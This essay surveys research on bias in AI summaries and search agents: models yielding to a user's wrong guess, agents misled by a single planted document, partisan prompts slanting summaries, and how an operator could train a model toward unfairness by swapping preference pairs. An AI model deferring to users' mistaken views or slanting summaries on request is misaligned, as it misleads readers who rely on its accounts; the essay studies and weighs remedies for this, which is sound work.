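A user who doubts their own view can tell an AI search tool to look for evidence against it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with invented facts so models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with 19 to 29 short documents. The simulated user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

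The wrong guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 34 for Qwen3-Next, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. An added instruction to search for evidence against the leading answer then had very uneven results:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in how often it opened contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | +30.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 points | +22.5 points |
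| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 points | +7.0 points |

MiniMax opened more of the right documents but gave more wrong answers, so reading contrary evidence does not guarantee that a model will use it. Another instruction told Qwen3-Next to read at least one source for each candidate answer, which barely changed its accuracy. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory. Each test question had one right answer, so the gains may not carry over to a summary of a dispute.

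Requiring a model to search for objections could make a good answer worse. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports that a single plausible but misleading document often led research agents to a false conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, sometimes after they had retrieved decisive evidence against that conclusion. In the vaccine example, this search would turn up the two poorly controlled studies, and the model might give them too much weight.

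Asking a model for opposing summaries means that no single summary has to represent both sides. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for automated journalism, writes one summary that agrees with a position and one that disagrees, then merges them under a prompt that emphasises equal representation. Merging seems a mistake when readers have time for both summaries, because they would notice what each leaves out by comparing them. Equal representation also risks false balance when one side has much better evidence.

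### Training on fairer summaries

A developer can build fairness into the model, so that users don't have to ask for it. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi did this by training models on pairs of fairer and less fair summaries:

1. The model summarises a set of documents, and software identifies which group of documents the summary represents too much and which too little.
2. The researchers remove a few documents from the overrepresented group and have the model write a second summary. They restore those documents, remove a few from the underrepresented group and get a third.
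3. Software picks the summary with the most equal coverage as the preferred example and the one with the least equal coverage as the rejected example.
4. Training makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely. Examples that counteract a lean across many recent summaries get more weight.

Training three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters reduced the average imbalance within a summary by 12% to 21%, and the consistent lean across many summaries by 62% to 73%. It therefore did far more to stop summaries from all leaning the same way than to balance each one. That would help a shop with thousands of summaries more than a reader who sees only one.

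The training did not measurably reduce the quality of the summaries. A model rated summaries from before and after training as about equally fluent, relevant and factual. A prompting method that the researchers tested for comparison improved overall fairness less and badly damaged the quality of Gemma 2's summaries.

However, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi used the same measure of coverage to choose the training examples and score the results, so some of the gain could come from learning to score well on that measure. People judged only 30 pairs of summaries, which compared the new method with ordinary preference training rather than with the untrained model. They rated the new method fairer in 18 pairs and the ordinary one fairer in nine. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but by a simple sign test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in 27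 pairs about 12% of the time.

### What the page can show

A page designer can move the summary below the reviews, where it had less influence in *First Impressions*. Labels and warnings have done little to stop biased text from changing people's minds. Showing frequencies looks more promising, because a chart of star ratings beside a positive summary can show that a fifth of buyers were unhappy, though not why. However, in the experiment by Govers and colleagues, percentages shifted readers towards the majority view. A shop could also link each bar of the chart to its reviews, which would at least make the complaints easy to find.

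Rewording a summary may reduce perceived bias less than automated tests predict. In two preregistered experiments on partisan news, *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that changing only the wording did not shift the judgements of readers on the opposing side, because the underlying argument stayed the same. Models used in place of readers overestimated how much the rewriting reduced perceived bias. Developers who rely on an AI judge to approve a remedy could therefore adopt one that has little effect on readers.

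### When someone wants the slant

All these methods assume that whoever controls the summary wants it to be fair. A shop that wants flattering summaries can leave out the counting step, suppress negative words and publish only the favourable one of two opposed summaries. With access to the model's weights, it could also train the model to be less fair by swapping the preferred and rejected examples.

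The assumption matters less when the person asking for slant isn't the one running the model. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five open models summarise transcripts of 100 videos of congressional proceedings. Another model scored the summaries for neutrality from 1 to 5. Partisan prompts lowered the average score from about 4.2 to about 2. Extra instructions to map the arguments on both sides and drop the requested slant raised it back to about 4.2, and training raised it to about 4.0.

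A provider could use such safeguards against its own customers, but a customer who runs a copy of an open model can omit them. The safeguards would also hinder users with a legitimate need for one side, such as a barrister who wants only the case for the defence, if they were applied to everyone. The scores come from an AI judge, so they don't show that readers would have found the corrected summaries fair.

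Readers need remedies that don't depend on the goodwill of whoever made the summary. Source links are the simplest, since anyone can follow them to find context that a summary dropped. Few people do, though, and *First Impressions* cites research showing that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on links. Xiao and colleagues point out that links also can't reveal a one-sided search. A steerer can accurately cite three favourable trials and link to all of them.

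An independent rerun can expose prompt-hacking, but it keeps any slant in the sources unless the person rerunning the summary also chooses the sources. Agreement between reruns is weak evidence of accuracy, because reruns with the same model can share its default slant. In one test by Xiao and colleagues, a method that gave every medical question the same answer was unaffected by the order of the documents but had the largest error of all the methods compared.

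Switching to another tool helps with that, but a disagreement between tools doesn't show which is right. When Xia and colleagues audited AI browsers, Edge gave 53% of right-leaning articles a more neutral summary, compared with 28% for Chrome and 19% for Comet. Rerunning a summary in a different browser could therefore change its political leaning even if nobody had slanted the original summary.

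Someone with no stake in the conclusion has no motive to steer the summary, and the tobacco reviews suggest how much that can matter. A consumer group could summarise kettle reviews, and a university library could summarise the studies of car bans. However, whoever funds this work may have a stake of their own. Having no stake also doesn't remove default slant. Edge neutralised right-leaning articles far more often than left-leaning ones, with no sign that anyone had asked it to.

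An independent summariser also needs independent access to the sources. If the shop deletes the complaints before the consumer group collects the reviews, a fair summary of what remains will be favourable. Rerunning the summary or checking its links won't reveal the deletions, because every rerun will also be favourable and every link will lead to a real review.
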